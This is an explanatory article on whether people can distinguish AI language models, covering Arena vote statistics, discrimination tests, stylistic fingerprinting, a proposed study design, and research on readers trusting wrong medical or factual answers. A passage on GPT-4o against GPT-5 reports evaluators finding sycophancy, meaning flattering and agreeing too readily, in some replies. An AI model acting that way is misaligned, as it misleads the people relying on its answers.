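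If c is the share of prompts on which A gives the better answer, and s is the chance that a voter picks the better answer, A's win rate is

w = cs + (1 − c)(1 − s) = 1/2 + 2(c − 1/2)(s − 1/2)

Model A wins a vote either when its answer is better and the voter recognizes this, or when its answer is worse and the voter misjudges it. A's win rate would therefore be the same if we swapped how often its answer is better with how often voters judge correctly. So even with a million votes, we can't tell whether a modest win rate is due to similar models or inattentive voters.

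| A gives the better answer | Voters pick the better answer | A's win rate | Two voters agree about a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% of prompts | 100% | 65% | 100% |
| 80% of prompts | 75% | 65% | 62.5% |
| 100% of prompts | 65% | 65% | 54.5% |

One solution, shown in the last column, is to give the same pair of answers to several people. Perfect judges always agree. If A is always better and each voter has a 65% chance of choosing it, two voters both choose A 42.25% of the time and both choose B 12.25% of the time, so they agree in 54.5% of cases. With ten voters per pair, perfect judges would always vote 10–0 or 0–10, while the inattentive voters would be unanimous on just over 1% of pairs. Arena can't easily run this check with its ordinary votes, because visitors type their own prompts and each pair of answers normally gets a single vote.

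Agreement shows that voters are responding to something in the answers, but that might just be a tidy table. Low agreement may mean that voters are guessing, or only that their tastes differ. To tell which, the experimenter can show people the same pair again some days later, with the sides swapped. Someone with a firm taste will pick the same answer again, while someone who is guessing will do so about half the time.

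Answers known to be right or wrong give a more direct measure. The experimenter collects pairs in which exactly one answer is right, so she knows c from checking the answers and can observe s. In the earlier example, where the two models answer correctly 90% and 80% of the time, the stronger one is right on 69% of these pairs, so even perfect voters would give it only 69% of the votes. Voters who spot the right answer three times out of four would give it 60%.

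### A triangle test on AI speech systems

A search up to December 2026 found no published triangle, ABX or same-different test in which people compared one language model's text with another's. Loth and colleagues came fairly close, but their readers judged whether a text seemed human. The best available template for such an experiment is an audio study, *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (Jepsen and Jensen, 2026), which tested four AI systems that remove noise from recorded speech.

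Jepsen and Jensen followed ISO's triangle test, using two systems' versions of the same four-second recording as the samples. In some trials, the clean original replaced one system's version. In a separate block, the listeners heard two versions and chose the one they would prefer for everyday listening, or "no preference". The study used 45 recordings and compared three pairs of versions for each. Ninety-two volunteers took part, with 30 trials planned per block.

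The listeners found the odd version in 1,775 of 2,541 trials, or 70%, where guessing would give 33%. The average for each pair ranged from 56% for the two systems hardest to tell apart to 83% for one system against the clean original. Scores for individual recordings ranged from 34%, which is no better than guessing, to 100%. Each recording received about 56 judgments, so chance would seldom move its score more than 12 points from the average. Whether people can tell two systems apart depends heavily on the recordings. Because the pairs were tested on different recordings, even their ranking by how easily people can tell them apart is uncertain.

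Listeners expressed a preference in 68% of trials. On average, they liked the output of one system, MambAttention, as much as the clean originals, even though they could tell the two apart more often than chance.

Jepsen and Jensen also checked whether standard quality metrics could predict what listeners noticed. Differences in PESQ, a formula engineers widely use to score speech, had almost no relation to the share of correct answers. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The best metric reached 0.62. This is a reason not to assume that a gap in benchmark scores between two language models predicts what their readers will notice.

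Much of the design would work for text, including the shared items, the separate blocks and the "no preference" option. The triangle would work less well. All three clips contain the same words, so a listener has to compare the sound, and it does no harm that two of the clips are copies. Listeners can also remember a four-second clip, while three chatbot answers take minutes to read and are hard to keep in mind together. Listeners notice noise at once, but a reader may have to look something up to find an error. The 70% score therefore doesn't estimate how well readers would do.

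### Recognising a style is not judging strength

Text contains plenty of evidence about which model wrote it. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on 10,000 answers from each of five chatbots. It correctly identified the source of new answers 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) reached 81% with eight models and a much simpler classifier, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

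Much of the evidence is in the choice of words. When Sun and colleagues removed the punctuation and shuffled the words of each answer, the classifier still got 88.9% right. When they blanked out the words and kept only the formatting (headings, bold type and lists), it got 73.1% right. Given only the first word fragment of each answer, it got about 50% right.

Some chatbots can now identify the source of a text without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 single texts and asked who wrote them. It named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But it never named the exact model for texts by the 24 models released in 2026, and usually chose an older one from the same company.

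Style is not a good guide to strength, because models of very different strength can be harder to tell apart by style than models of similar size. Sun and colleagues' classifier distinguished Google's Gemma 2 9B from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, which are similar in size, with 99.9% accuracy. Its accuracy was only 83.4% for Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 72B, although the second is ten times as large and much more capable. Modarres and colleagues got 61% for the 8B and 70B versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, where guessing gives 50%.

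A weaker model can also pick up a stronger one's style. When Sun and colleagues trained two different models on the same ChatGPT conversations, a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. In the experiment by Desai and colleagues, the three best detectors attributed nearly all texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude, which fits reports that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers. Someone who has learned to recognise Claude's style might well make the same mistake.

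These results show that hiding the names may not make a comparison blind for experienced users. A reader who recognises a model's style can vote for it because of its reputation, and she can pass a same-different test without knowing which model is more capable. The results don't show that ordinary readers can recognise models, since few people have studied 10,000 labelled answers.

### A design for two chat models

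The following design would test whether ordinary users can tell model A from model B, where A scores higher on benchmarks. It separately measures whether users notice a difference, which model they prefer, and whether they can identify the stronger one.

The experimenter recruits 600 adults who use a chatbot at least once a week and gives them no training. She asks how well they know each topic, because Loth and colleagues found that people who reported more expertise judged more accurately (a correlation of 0.35). She assigns half of them to read answers without formatting and half to read answers as the models wrote them.

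**Prompts.** She takes 200 everyday prompts from real conversations and has each model answer each one twice. She also needs 100 questions with checkable answers, 50 that only A gets right and 50 that only B gets right, so that a reader who recognises A's style and always chooses it will score exactly 50%. If A and B succeed 90% and 80% of the time and err independently, she will have to try about 625 questions to find 50 that only B gets right.

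**Formatting cues.** Modarres and colleagues removed cues in steps. Their classifier's accuracy fell from 81% to 76% without the first and last words of each answer, to 72% without layout, and to 67% without capitals and punctuation. Accuracy was still 56% when the answers were completely paraphrased and stripped in the same way. For human readers, the experimenter should remove only stock greetings, closing offers of help and layout, because people struggle to read text without punctuation and a paraphrase could correct an error or add one. The experimenter could instead tell the models to write plain text, but this might change what they say, and in tests by Sun and colleagues it lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 91.4%.

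**Tasks.** Each group of 300 does the reading tasks in two sessions, and nobody sees the same prompt twice except in the planned repeats.

| Task | Trials per person | Judgments per group | Correct by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate how different two answers are, from 0 to 5 | 8 same-model and 8 mixed pairs | 4,800 | no right answer; same-model pairs are the baseline |
| Choose the preferred answer, or "no preference" (half the group) | 12 mixed pairs, 4 of them repeated later | 1,800 and 600 repeats | no right answer |
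| Choose the answer from the stronger model (other half) | 12 mixed pairs | 1,800 | 50% |
| Choose the correct answer | 10 pairs with one right answer | 3,000 | 50% |
| Say on which of three days the model was different (formatted group only) | 5 rounds of three days | 1,500 | 33% |

One group of people says which answer they prefer and another says which is stronger, because people who have just picked a favorite will probably call it the stronger one. The task of finding correct answers comes last among the reading tasks because it teaches people to look for errors.

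Each person also gets two easy pairs that include an answer from a very weak model, to check that she is reading attentively. In *Hearing's Blind Spots*, Gupta (2026) used a similar check in an ABX pilot on synthetic speech, and the single listener identified all six heavily degraded clips. The other conditions also had only six trials each, too few to settle much, because someone guessing would get at least five right 11% of the time.

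**Length of use.** Users may notice errors and odd behaviour only after days of work, so the 300 people who read formatted answers also use an unnamed chatbot for 15 days. In every three-day period, one model answers on two days and the other on one, with all six orders used equally often. Participants send at least five messages of their own each day and say at the end of each period which day had the different model. This is a triangle test in which the two "identical" samples, the days with the same model, vary naturally. Participants know that the model will change, so they will probably notice more than people whose provider replaces a model without telling them.

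**Sample size.** The study should be able to detect a d' as small as 0.7, which corresponds to being right 69% of the time in a 2-AFC. Reaching 80% power takes about 1,100 ratings of each kind of pair, according to the approximate formula in Bi and Kuesten, and the design provides 2,400. The three-day test needs about 750 judgments, and the design provides 1,500. About 620 judgments are needed to detect that people choose the correct answer, or the stronger model's answer, 55% of the time.

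The surplus is necessary because judgments of the same pair aren't independent. If m people judge each pair and their judgments have a correlation of r, then N judgments are worth only about

N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With an r of 0.1, the 3,000 choices of the correct answer, 30 for each pair, are worth about 770. The 1,800 choices of the stronger model, nine for each pair, are worth 1,000. Additional prompts therefore add more information than additional readers. Judgments by the same person are also related, so the experimenter should run a pilot to measure both effects and simulate the full study before fixing its size.

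**Analysis.** The experimenter fits a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between prompts, and estimates how much higher the mixed pairs score than the average of the two kinds of same-model pair. She decides in advance to call the models similar only if the whole confidence interval for d' lies below 0.7. She uses the preference votes to calculate how often two people agree about a pair and how often one person makes the same choice again. She calculates s directly from the choices of the correct answer, overall and for each level of expertise.

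If the mixed pairs got clearly higher ratings and people repeated their preferences consistently, but they picked the correct answer only 52% of the time, they would be noticing and judging style, and their preference votes would be a poor measure of capability. If they instead picked the correct answer 80% of the time but chose the stronger model only 55% of the time on everyday prompts, the more likely explanation would be that the stronger model's advantage rarely shows on such prompts.

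## What millions of blind votes show

An Arena vote resembles a two-alternative forced-choice (2-AFC) test, except that nobody tells the voter which quality to judge. But if benchmarks show which of the two models is stronger, we can count each vote for that model as correct and calculate how often voters are right. Someone who simply prefers the weaker model's manner counts as wrong, so the score measures how well votes identify the stronger model. People may notice many differences that it doesn't measure.

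### A large model against a small one

Meta released Llama 3 in two sizes, 8B and 70B, named for how many billions of adjustable numbers each contains. The larger model does much better on benchmarks. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports that it won 64.7% of the pair's 7,797 decisive votes on Arena. Under the 2-AFC formula, that win rate corresponds to a d' of about 0.53, with a sampling-error range of about 0.49 to 0.57.

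The d' of 0.53 between the two Llamas is about half the value of 1 that Wichchukit and O'Mahony treat as the threshold of perception. If two lemonades differed by the same amount, tasters in a triangle test would pick the odd one out of three about 36% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing. A single user comparing the two Llamas would need about 70 decisive votes for an 80% chance of a significant result.

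Other pairs of models give similar figures. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models that did not change. Where two models' scores differed by at least 20 points, the higher-scoring one won 66.7% of 646,299 decisive votes, for a d' of 0.61. But the scores come from the same votes, so this figure mainly shows that voters keep favouring the same models. The Llama result is better evidence about capability because benchmarks, not votes, establish which model is stronger.

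Both figures exclude votes that didn't pick a winner. In the data of Chen and colleagues, 19% of votes were ties and 17% were "both are bad", a share that grew as voters became harder to please. A real 2-AFC test would have made these voters choose a model. Bakshi and colleagues found that 43% of votes between two sizes of one model were not decisive. If that held for the Llamas, and if those voters would have split evenly when forced to choose, the larger model's share would drop to 58% and d' to 0.3. Some of them would probably have leaned toward the larger model, so the true d' may lie between 0.3 and 0.53.

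### Noisy voters or uneven answers

With lemonade, d' measures the taster's perception because the recipes stay the same from glass to glass. Every Arena vote comes with a new prompt, so the quality of a model's answers can vary. As in the earlier example of a 65% win rate, the larger Llama may lose votes because voters misjudge its answers or because its answers are sometimes worse.

Suppose that the stronger model's advantage averages δ and varies between prompts with a standard deviation of τ, both in units of the noise in a single impression. The chance that a voter picks the stronger model is then

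p = Φ(δ/√(2 + τ²))

A win rate of 64.7% is consistent with different values of τ, and the votes alone can't show which is right. If τ is 0, the formula is the ordinary 2-AFC one, and δ is 0.53. The larger Llama's answer is then always slightly better, and voters often miss the difference. If τ is 1.41, δ is 0.75. The smaller Llama then gives the better answer on 30% of prompts, and voters are more perceptive than a d' of 0.53 suggests.

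Answers from the same model also vary a great deal in accuracy. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, had an AI judge score the factual accuracy of 256,634 Arena answers from 0 to 10. Among the 20 models with the most answers, average scores ranged from 6.5 to 8.8. Across all 105 models, differences between the models' averages accounted for only 9% of the variance in scores, and variation among answers from the same model accounted for the other 91%. Models with better benchmark results did tend to have higher average accuracy (a correlation of 0.66), but a single answer is weak evidence of how strong a model is.

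These numbers give a rough upper limit on how well voters could tell the models apart. The scores have a standard deviation of 3.0 overall, or about 2.9 within a typical model. The highest and lowest of those 20 averages differ by 2.3 points, so a reader who judged only accuracy, and scored it as well as the AI judge, would distinguish those two models with a d' of about 0.8. This is an approximation, because 40% of the answers got a perfect 10 and the scores are far from a bell curve.

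Real voters care about other things too. Fradkin and colleagues estimated how much each user cared about accuracy, length, tables and other features. They then simulated a program that, given a user's tastes, chose the most suitable of ten models' answers. Its choices would beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model in their sample, in 65% of comparisons, although the models it chose had lower benchmark scores on average (63 against 70). So matching answers to a user's tastes would win about as large a share of the votes as replacing the small Llama with the large one.

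### Near-copies are either tied or clearly separated

The larger Llama model also beat the smaller one by more than their results against all the other models would suggest. From those results, the Bradley-Terry method predicts that the larger model will win 60.3% of decisive votes between the two, a lead of 73 points. Their direct votes imply a lead of 105 points.

Bakshi and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. Before using any votes, they labelled each pair as versions of one model from different dates, sizes of one generation, other models from one company, or unrelated models. They then estimated a multiplier k for each kind of pair:

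log-odds that A beats B = k × (A's score − B's score)

The log-odds are the logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by B's. The predicted log-odds are multiplied by k, which is 1 for unrelated models. k was 1.37 (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76) for versions of one model, 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) for sizes of one model, and 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) for other models from one company. A k of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%, and one of 55% to 57%.

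The estimate for versions is the least certain. It rests on 17 pairs and falls to 1.21 if ties stay in the analysis, while the estimate for sizes barely changes. In a much smaller set of votes from 2025, k was 1.24 for versions and 1.15 for sizes. Together, the 2025 estimates differ significantly from 1, though the individual ones are uncertain. The effect barely changes the leaderboard. About 89% of votes are between unrelated models, and when Bakshi and colleagues corrected for the effect, no model moved by more than 8 points. The effect matters more to a company that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one. In the researchers' simulations, about 260 direct votes between the two versions were enough to estimate the new one's win rate to within 3 percentage points, while predictions from votes against other models stayed 2.5 percentage points off no matter how many votes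 were added.

Voters also declined to choose more often when the two models were related. They picked no winner in 44% of votes between versions of the same model and 43% of votes between sizes, compared with 35% for unrelated models. (These shares must include "both are bad" votes, because plain ties made up only 19% of all votes in the same data.) It seems contradictory that people find related models harder to choose between, yet agree more about which is better when they do choose.

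The usual explanation is that the noise in two similar impressions is partly shared. Bakshi and colleagues recall an example from the economist Gérard Debreu, in which a listener compares two recordings of the same piece of music. Her liking for the piece raises or lowers her opinion of both, so it drops out of the comparison and small differences in the performance decide. In the same way, a voter who dislikes bullet points will mark down both Llamas. If the two impressions have a correlation of ρ, the 2-AFC formula becomes

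p = Φ(d'/√(2(1 − ρ)))

As ρ rises, the denominator shrinks, so the same d' gives a more lopsided vote. If impressions of unrelated models are uncorrelated, a k of 1.37 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.47, and a k of 1.26 to about 0.37.

Shared noise can also explain the ties. Suppose a voter chooses "tie" when two answers seem less than 0.66 units apart, and the better model is 0.36 units ahead on average. If ρ is 0, 35% of her votes are ties and the better model wins 64% of the rest. If ρ is 0.4, 43% are ties and the better model wins 69% of the rest. Because her impressions of the two answers rise and fall together, they are close more often, and the weaker model less often gets far enough ahead by chance to win. Both answers also fall below her standards more often, which should increase "both are bad" votes.

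Some direct evidence supports this account. In PRISM, a project in which 1,396 people rated several answers on one screen, Bakshi and colleagues found that ratings of two versions of the same model moved together, with a residual correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. But near-copies may get similar ratings partly because of the prompts rather than the voter. When AI judges compared answers from eight models, two versions of the same model tended to do well on the same prompts. We can't tell from Arena votes how much each source contributes.

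### Does limited attention explain the votes?

One might have expected the opposite result, that voters would be least decisive about models that are hard to tell apart. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, offers a theory that seems to imply this. Xing treats voters as people with limited time to read, and writes the log-odds of their choice as

log-odds that A beats B = η + βΔ

Δ is the difference in value a voter would see if she thought the matter through. β measures how much attention she gives it, and η covers habits such as favouring the left-hand answer or a familiar format.

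An even vote can arise in two ways, which Xing calls "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". Two equally good packing lists are close. If one of two summaries of a medical report omits a dangerous drug interaction, the difference is large but hidden, and readers who don't consult the report may split evenly. A Bradley-Terry score treats the answers as equal in both cases. More votes can help reveal a hidden difference, but when attention (β) is low, the number needed grows with the inverse square of β. Halving attention therefore requires about four times as many votes, and with no attention at all, no number of votes is enough.

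Uneven attention can put models in the wrong order even when the majority picks the better model in every pair. In Xing's example, model A is better than B, and B is better than C. A beats each of the others in only 52.5% of votes because its advantage is hard to see, while B beats C in 62%. If each pair gets the same number of votes, the best-fitting scores place B about 12 points above A, because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

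If near-copies are hard to tell apart, β should be low for them and their votes should be close to even. Bakshi and colleagues point out that Arena's votes show the reverse, which is a good reason to doubt that similarity itself makes voters inattentive. This doesn't refute Xing's model, which allows any β for any pair. Bakshi and colleagues found that similar wording and formatting predicted decisive votes better than similar meaning did. Perhaps answers with nearly the same wording take less attention to compare.

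Xing's own evidence from Arena is suggestive at best. Xing searched 15,001 decisive votes on 32 models for cycles of preference that no single set of scores can reproduce. These cycles made up 4.2% of the pattern in the votes, compared with about 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone, and the excess was largest for programming prompts. Uneven attention would produce such cycles, but so would shared noise between near-copies and, as Xing acknowledges, pooling votes from different people and prompts.

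### What a tie says about the prompt

Rating systems that count ties usually treat them as a sign that the two models are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. They had GPT-4.1 rate the prompts from 3,000 Arena comparisons for difficulty and subjectivity, each on a scale from 0 to 5. Ties (including "both are bad") were 1.37 times as likely for prompts rated 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely for those rated 0 for subjectivity. Any model can answer a very easy question, and two models that correctly answer a question with a single right answer will often say much the same thing.

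The models' scores mattered much less. Across 106,000 comparisons, pairs with nearly equal scores tied about as often as pairs with fairly different scores. Ties were slightly less common only in the tenth of comparisons with the largest gaps. Tang and colleagues also ran four rating systems twice, once counting ties and once ignoring them when updating the scores. Ignoring ties made the systems 0.5% to 3% better on average at predicting later votes, even though those votes included ties. Throwing away the same number of votes at random brought no improvement.

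A user who sees two equally good answers to an easy question therefore learns very little about the models. This also fits the finding by Bakshi and colleagues that models that are near-copies of each other tie more often than other pairs with similar score gaps. Voters seem to declare a tie because the two answers are alike, and two equally strong models may still write very different answers.

### Where voters separate models well

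Arena's text leaderboard of 22 November 2026, which draws on 9.24 million votes for 427 models, shows only small gaps between the top models. The leader, a version of Google's Gemini 4, had 1,527 points, 7 more than the runner-up and 34 more than the model in 15th place. It should therefore win 51% of decisive votes against the runner-up and 55% against the 15th-placed model. A single user would need to cast about 9,500 decisive votes to distinguish the 7-point lead from chance at the usual 95% standard. For software and IT prompts, the top two models were one point apart, and a user would need about 460,000 decisive votes to detect that gap.

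Voters pick the stronger model more often when the two models' ratings are further apart. Granite 4.1 8B, a small model from IBM, had 1,305 points on the same leaderboard, so the leader should win 78% of decisive votes against it. That corresponds to a 2-AFC d' of about 1.1.

Harder prompts can separate models that otherwise score about the same. In December 2025, LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared models' scores on general prompts with their scores on the hardest prompts from expert users. On general prompts, xAI's Grok 4.1 had 1,465 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had 1,460. On expert prompts, Opus had 1,545 and Grok had 1,440. The 105-point gap means Opus should win 64.7% of decisive votes, the same share the large Llama won against the small one. LMArena picked this pair because it is striking, and most models' scores changed much less. Models that reason at length before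 answering gained a median of 15 points on expert prompts, while the others lost a median of 9.

This comparison changes both the prompts and the voters, so we can't tell whether experts read more carefully or ask questions that expose more weaknesses. An older test suggests that prompts alone can have a very large effect. Chiang and colleagues at LMSYS had the same AI judge compare GPT-4 with the weaker Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, but only 53% of those on film recommendations. A user who asked mostly about films would have had little chance of discovering which model was stronger.

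Users can also separate models clearly when the product is more than a chat reply. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a site where people upload their own data and two anonymous models each write a complete analysis. The reports averaged 13 pages with about ten figures. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models and could not declare a tie. Claude Opus 5 won 324 of its 366 comparisons, or 88.5%, partly because some of its opponents were much weaker. But it also led the runner-up, GPT-5.6 Sol, by 133 points, which should give it about 68% of the votes between the two, compared with 51% for the leader of the text leaderboard.

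Longer reports on users' own data give them more to judge, but they may not be judging whether the analysis is right. Voters most often said they preferred a report because it was "more complete" (61% of the votes with a stated reason), ahead of "more accurate" (48%). Reports with more figures and tables also tended to win, even with the models and several other features held constant. Sun, Huang and colleagues also asked three AI judges to assess 500 of the comparisons. In 37 of them, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 15 of those 37 cases, which is consistent with chance, while the AI judges chose it in 25 to 29. There was therefore no sign that users favoured correctness when it conflicted with better figures.

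### Do experts agree with the crowd?

In 2024, Chiang and colleagues checked Arena's votes by having experts, graduate students from Berkeley, judge the same answers. The students looked up facts and spent three to five minutes on each comparison. They agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues took this as evidence that the votes were decent, and attributed most of the gap between the two rates to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

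Voters and experts would often agree by chance, because one model in each comparison was much stronger. Voters gave GPT-4 Turbo 81.2% of the wins against Llama 2 13B, and one of the experts gave it 89.4%. If their choices on individual prompts were independent, they would agree about 75% of the time, but they actually agreed 72.8% of the time. Voters agreed with the other expert 77.8% of the time, compared with 73% expected by chance. These chance levels treat every vote as decisive, and ties would lower them. The win rates are more informative than the agreement rates. Measured by d', voters separated the two models by about 1.25 and the experts by 1.6 and 1.8, so careful checking made the stronger model's advantage considerably clearer.

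Voters agree with experts more when they can see the result. *BigCodeArena* (2025) describes a programming arena where people can run the code that models write. Two experienced programmers re-judged 470 of its comparisons and agreed with the original voters about as often as with each other. Kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.61 and 0.72 between the voters and the two experts, and 0.67 between the experts. In *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (2025), models had to write programs that animate a moving body as a set of dots. Anyone can see whether the body moves properly, and voters agreed with experts more than 84% of the time, though the experts agreed with each other even more often.

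| What people compared | Voters and experts agree | Experts agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Chat answers, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B | 73% and 78% | 90% |
| Chat answers, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74% and 83% | 79% |
| Programs that people can run (*BigCodeArena*) | 80% and 86% | 83% |
| Animations of moving bodies (*Can Large Models Fool the Eye?*) | 84% to 89% | 95% and 96% |

Surge AI is much more critical of Arena's voters. It checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, which it attributes to voters' preference for confident, heavily formatted answers. Surge AI sells human evaluation, so it has an interest in finding Arena's votes unreliable. If its figure were typical, voters would do no better than chance, and the larger Llama could hardly have won 64.7% of nearly 8,000 votes.

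Voters and experts can disagree about many answers and still rank the models alike, because individual mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of votes. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares the judgments of ordinary crowdworkers with those of screened experts on two sets of answers. The two groups often disagreed about individual pairs of answers but put the models in exactly the same order. However, they ranked only a few models. According to the paper, the two groups' win rates differed by enough to change the order on a longer leaderboard, where neighbouring models are closer together.

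## What controlled experiments show about answers and results

Arena's visitors choose their own prompts, and nobody records what they do with the answers. In a controlled experiment, researchers decide who uses which model and for which tasks. They can then check whether readers recognised a wrong answer, or whether people did better work with a stronger model.

### GPT-4o against GPT-5

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was cold. In response, the evaluation company Surge AI ran a blind comparison of the two models at its own expense. Its 490 paid evaluators spent 750 hours on 850 conversations. They wrote prompts on personal topics, such as a request for life advice or a complaint about a bad day, and saw an unlabeled reply from each model. They assessed both replies on qualities such as length, tone and emotional intelligence,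 then gave an overall preference on a seven-point scale.

The evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and 9% were ties. This doesn't establish that people prefer either model, although Surge AI describes the result as a clear preference. If everyone had chosen at random, the split would be at least this uneven about one time in seven.

VentureBeat reported in August 2025 that a slight majority of the people who posted their results from a public website on social media had instead preferred GPT-5. Visitors to the site, which was run by an anonymous developer, compared replies from the two models over 5, 10 or 20 rounds and then learned which model they had chosen more often. There was no official count, and the people who posted results had sought out the test and chosen to share their scores, so they may not resemble other users. Most individual scores were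 also weak evidence of a preference. A person who guesses will choose the same model in all five rounds 6% of the time, so even that result misses the usual 95% standard. Over 20 rounds, a visitor would have to choose one model at least 15 times to meet it.

Neither comparison tested GPT-5's strengths well. According to VentureBeat, it scored 74.9% on a benchmark of real programming tasks, compared with 30.8% for GPT-4o. But Surge AI left out technical topics, and both comparisons used a version of GPT-5 that doesn't reason before answering.

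People noticed differences between the models even though preferences were nearly even. The website's developer told both models to write short replies without formatting because it was otherwise "too easy to see which one is which". Surge AI's evaluators reported at least a minor problem with sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily) in 9% of GPT-4o's replies and 2% of GPT-5's.

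We can express both results as a d'. When judges say whether each sample has a certain quality, d' is the difference between z(p) for the two products. Here p is the share of "yes" answers, and z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve below which a share p of draws fall. For sycophancy, this gives

d' = z(0.09) − z(0.02) = −1.34 + 2.05 = 0.71

GPT-4o won 52.7% of the decisive choices, which gives a d' of only 0.10 if we treat the preferences as a two-alternative forced-choice test. Both figures are rough, but they show that a difference in tone can be much easier to see in the ratings than in the preferences.

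The evaluators' comments explain why. One, frustrated by a lack of success at dating, wanted practical advice and found GPT-4o's reassurance excessive. Another acknowledged that GPT-5 gave useful advice but preferred GPT-4o because it felt like talking to a friend. Both noticed GPT-4o's warmth but disagreed about whether it was welcome. The same person's preference may also change depending on why she is asking. On the public site, many technical users reported preferring GPT-5's directness, while people who used chatbots for emotional support or creative work often preferred GPT-4o.

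### Can readers recognise a wrong answer?

Whether a factual answer is right, unlike whether it is warm, doesn't depend on who reads it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can tell if a model's answer is right. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Two groups saw multiple-choice questions of high-school to professional difficulty, answered by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. A third group saw trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o.

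The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, which users normally don't see. For multiple-choice questions, this confidence was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option relative to the others. For trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". They picked questions from the whole range of model confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly.

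They scored people and models by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A judge who can't tell right answers from wrong ones scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1. Since AUC is the chance of picking the right answer from a pair, we can convert it to d' with the 2-AFC formula.

| Answers from | Readers' AUC | Readers' d' | AUC of the model's own confidence | d' of the model's own confidence |
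|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (multiple choice) | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| PaLM 2 (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o, small version (trivia) | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 1.10 |

Readers did only slightly better than chance. The models' internal probabilities contained much more information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations didn't convey most of it to readers.

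In a second experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure, in three lengths. The shortest was a single sentence of about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", and the longest was typically 64 to 115 words. Readers trusted answers less when the wording was unsure, as they should. They also trusted answers more when the explanation was longer. The extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, as their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence. Longer explanations could therefore lead readers to put more trust in a model's wrong answers.

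The wording in this experiment was unrelated to how confident the model was. The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, so that unsure wording came with low confidence. In this subset, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than in the first experiment. This suggests that people can use accurate signals of doubt. The matching wording didn't help them answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, because they could recognise a doubtful answer without knowing a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants adopted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

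An AUC of 0.6 would make it very hard to recognise the stronger of two models. The two models in the earlier examples answer 90% and 80% of questions correctly. If a user picks the right answer 60% of the time when only one model is right, they would choose the stronger model in about 54% of those cases. Only about a quarter of all questions are like this, and if the user's choices on the rest split evenly, they would choose the stronger model 51% of the time overall. Even a user who always recognised the right answer would choose the stronger model only 55% of the time.

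Users may do better than this in practice. Participants rated one answer at a time, whereas a user who sees two conflicting answers knows that at least one is wrong. The researchers also told the trivia group not to look anything up. But newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, which gives users fewer chances to catch one.

Readers can also fail to notice when a model is right and they are wrong. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested this with people who rated the accuracy of false statements and read a model's responses to them. Some responses said outright that the statement was false, some only hinted at it, some agreed first and then hinted, and some simply agreed. Most forms of pushback did not reliably make it clear that the statement was false. A user who misses a gentle correction will have trouble telling a model that caught her mistake from one that agreed with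 her.

### What experts see that other readers miss

Failing to recognise a bad medical answer can be dangerous. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions that patients had asked on an online health service and had a language model answer them. Four physicians judged whether each answer was accurate, with "yes", "maybe" or "no", and the researchers classed 56% of the answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low. They then showed ordinary people both kinds, along with answers that doctors had written on the service.

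Most physicians had doubts about the AI's low-accuracy answers, but 96 people who rated the answers without knowing who had written them found these about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers. They also said they were very likely to follow the potentially harmful advice in them. They rated the AI's high-accuracy answers significantly higher than the doctors' answers, so they may have noticed some difference in quality.

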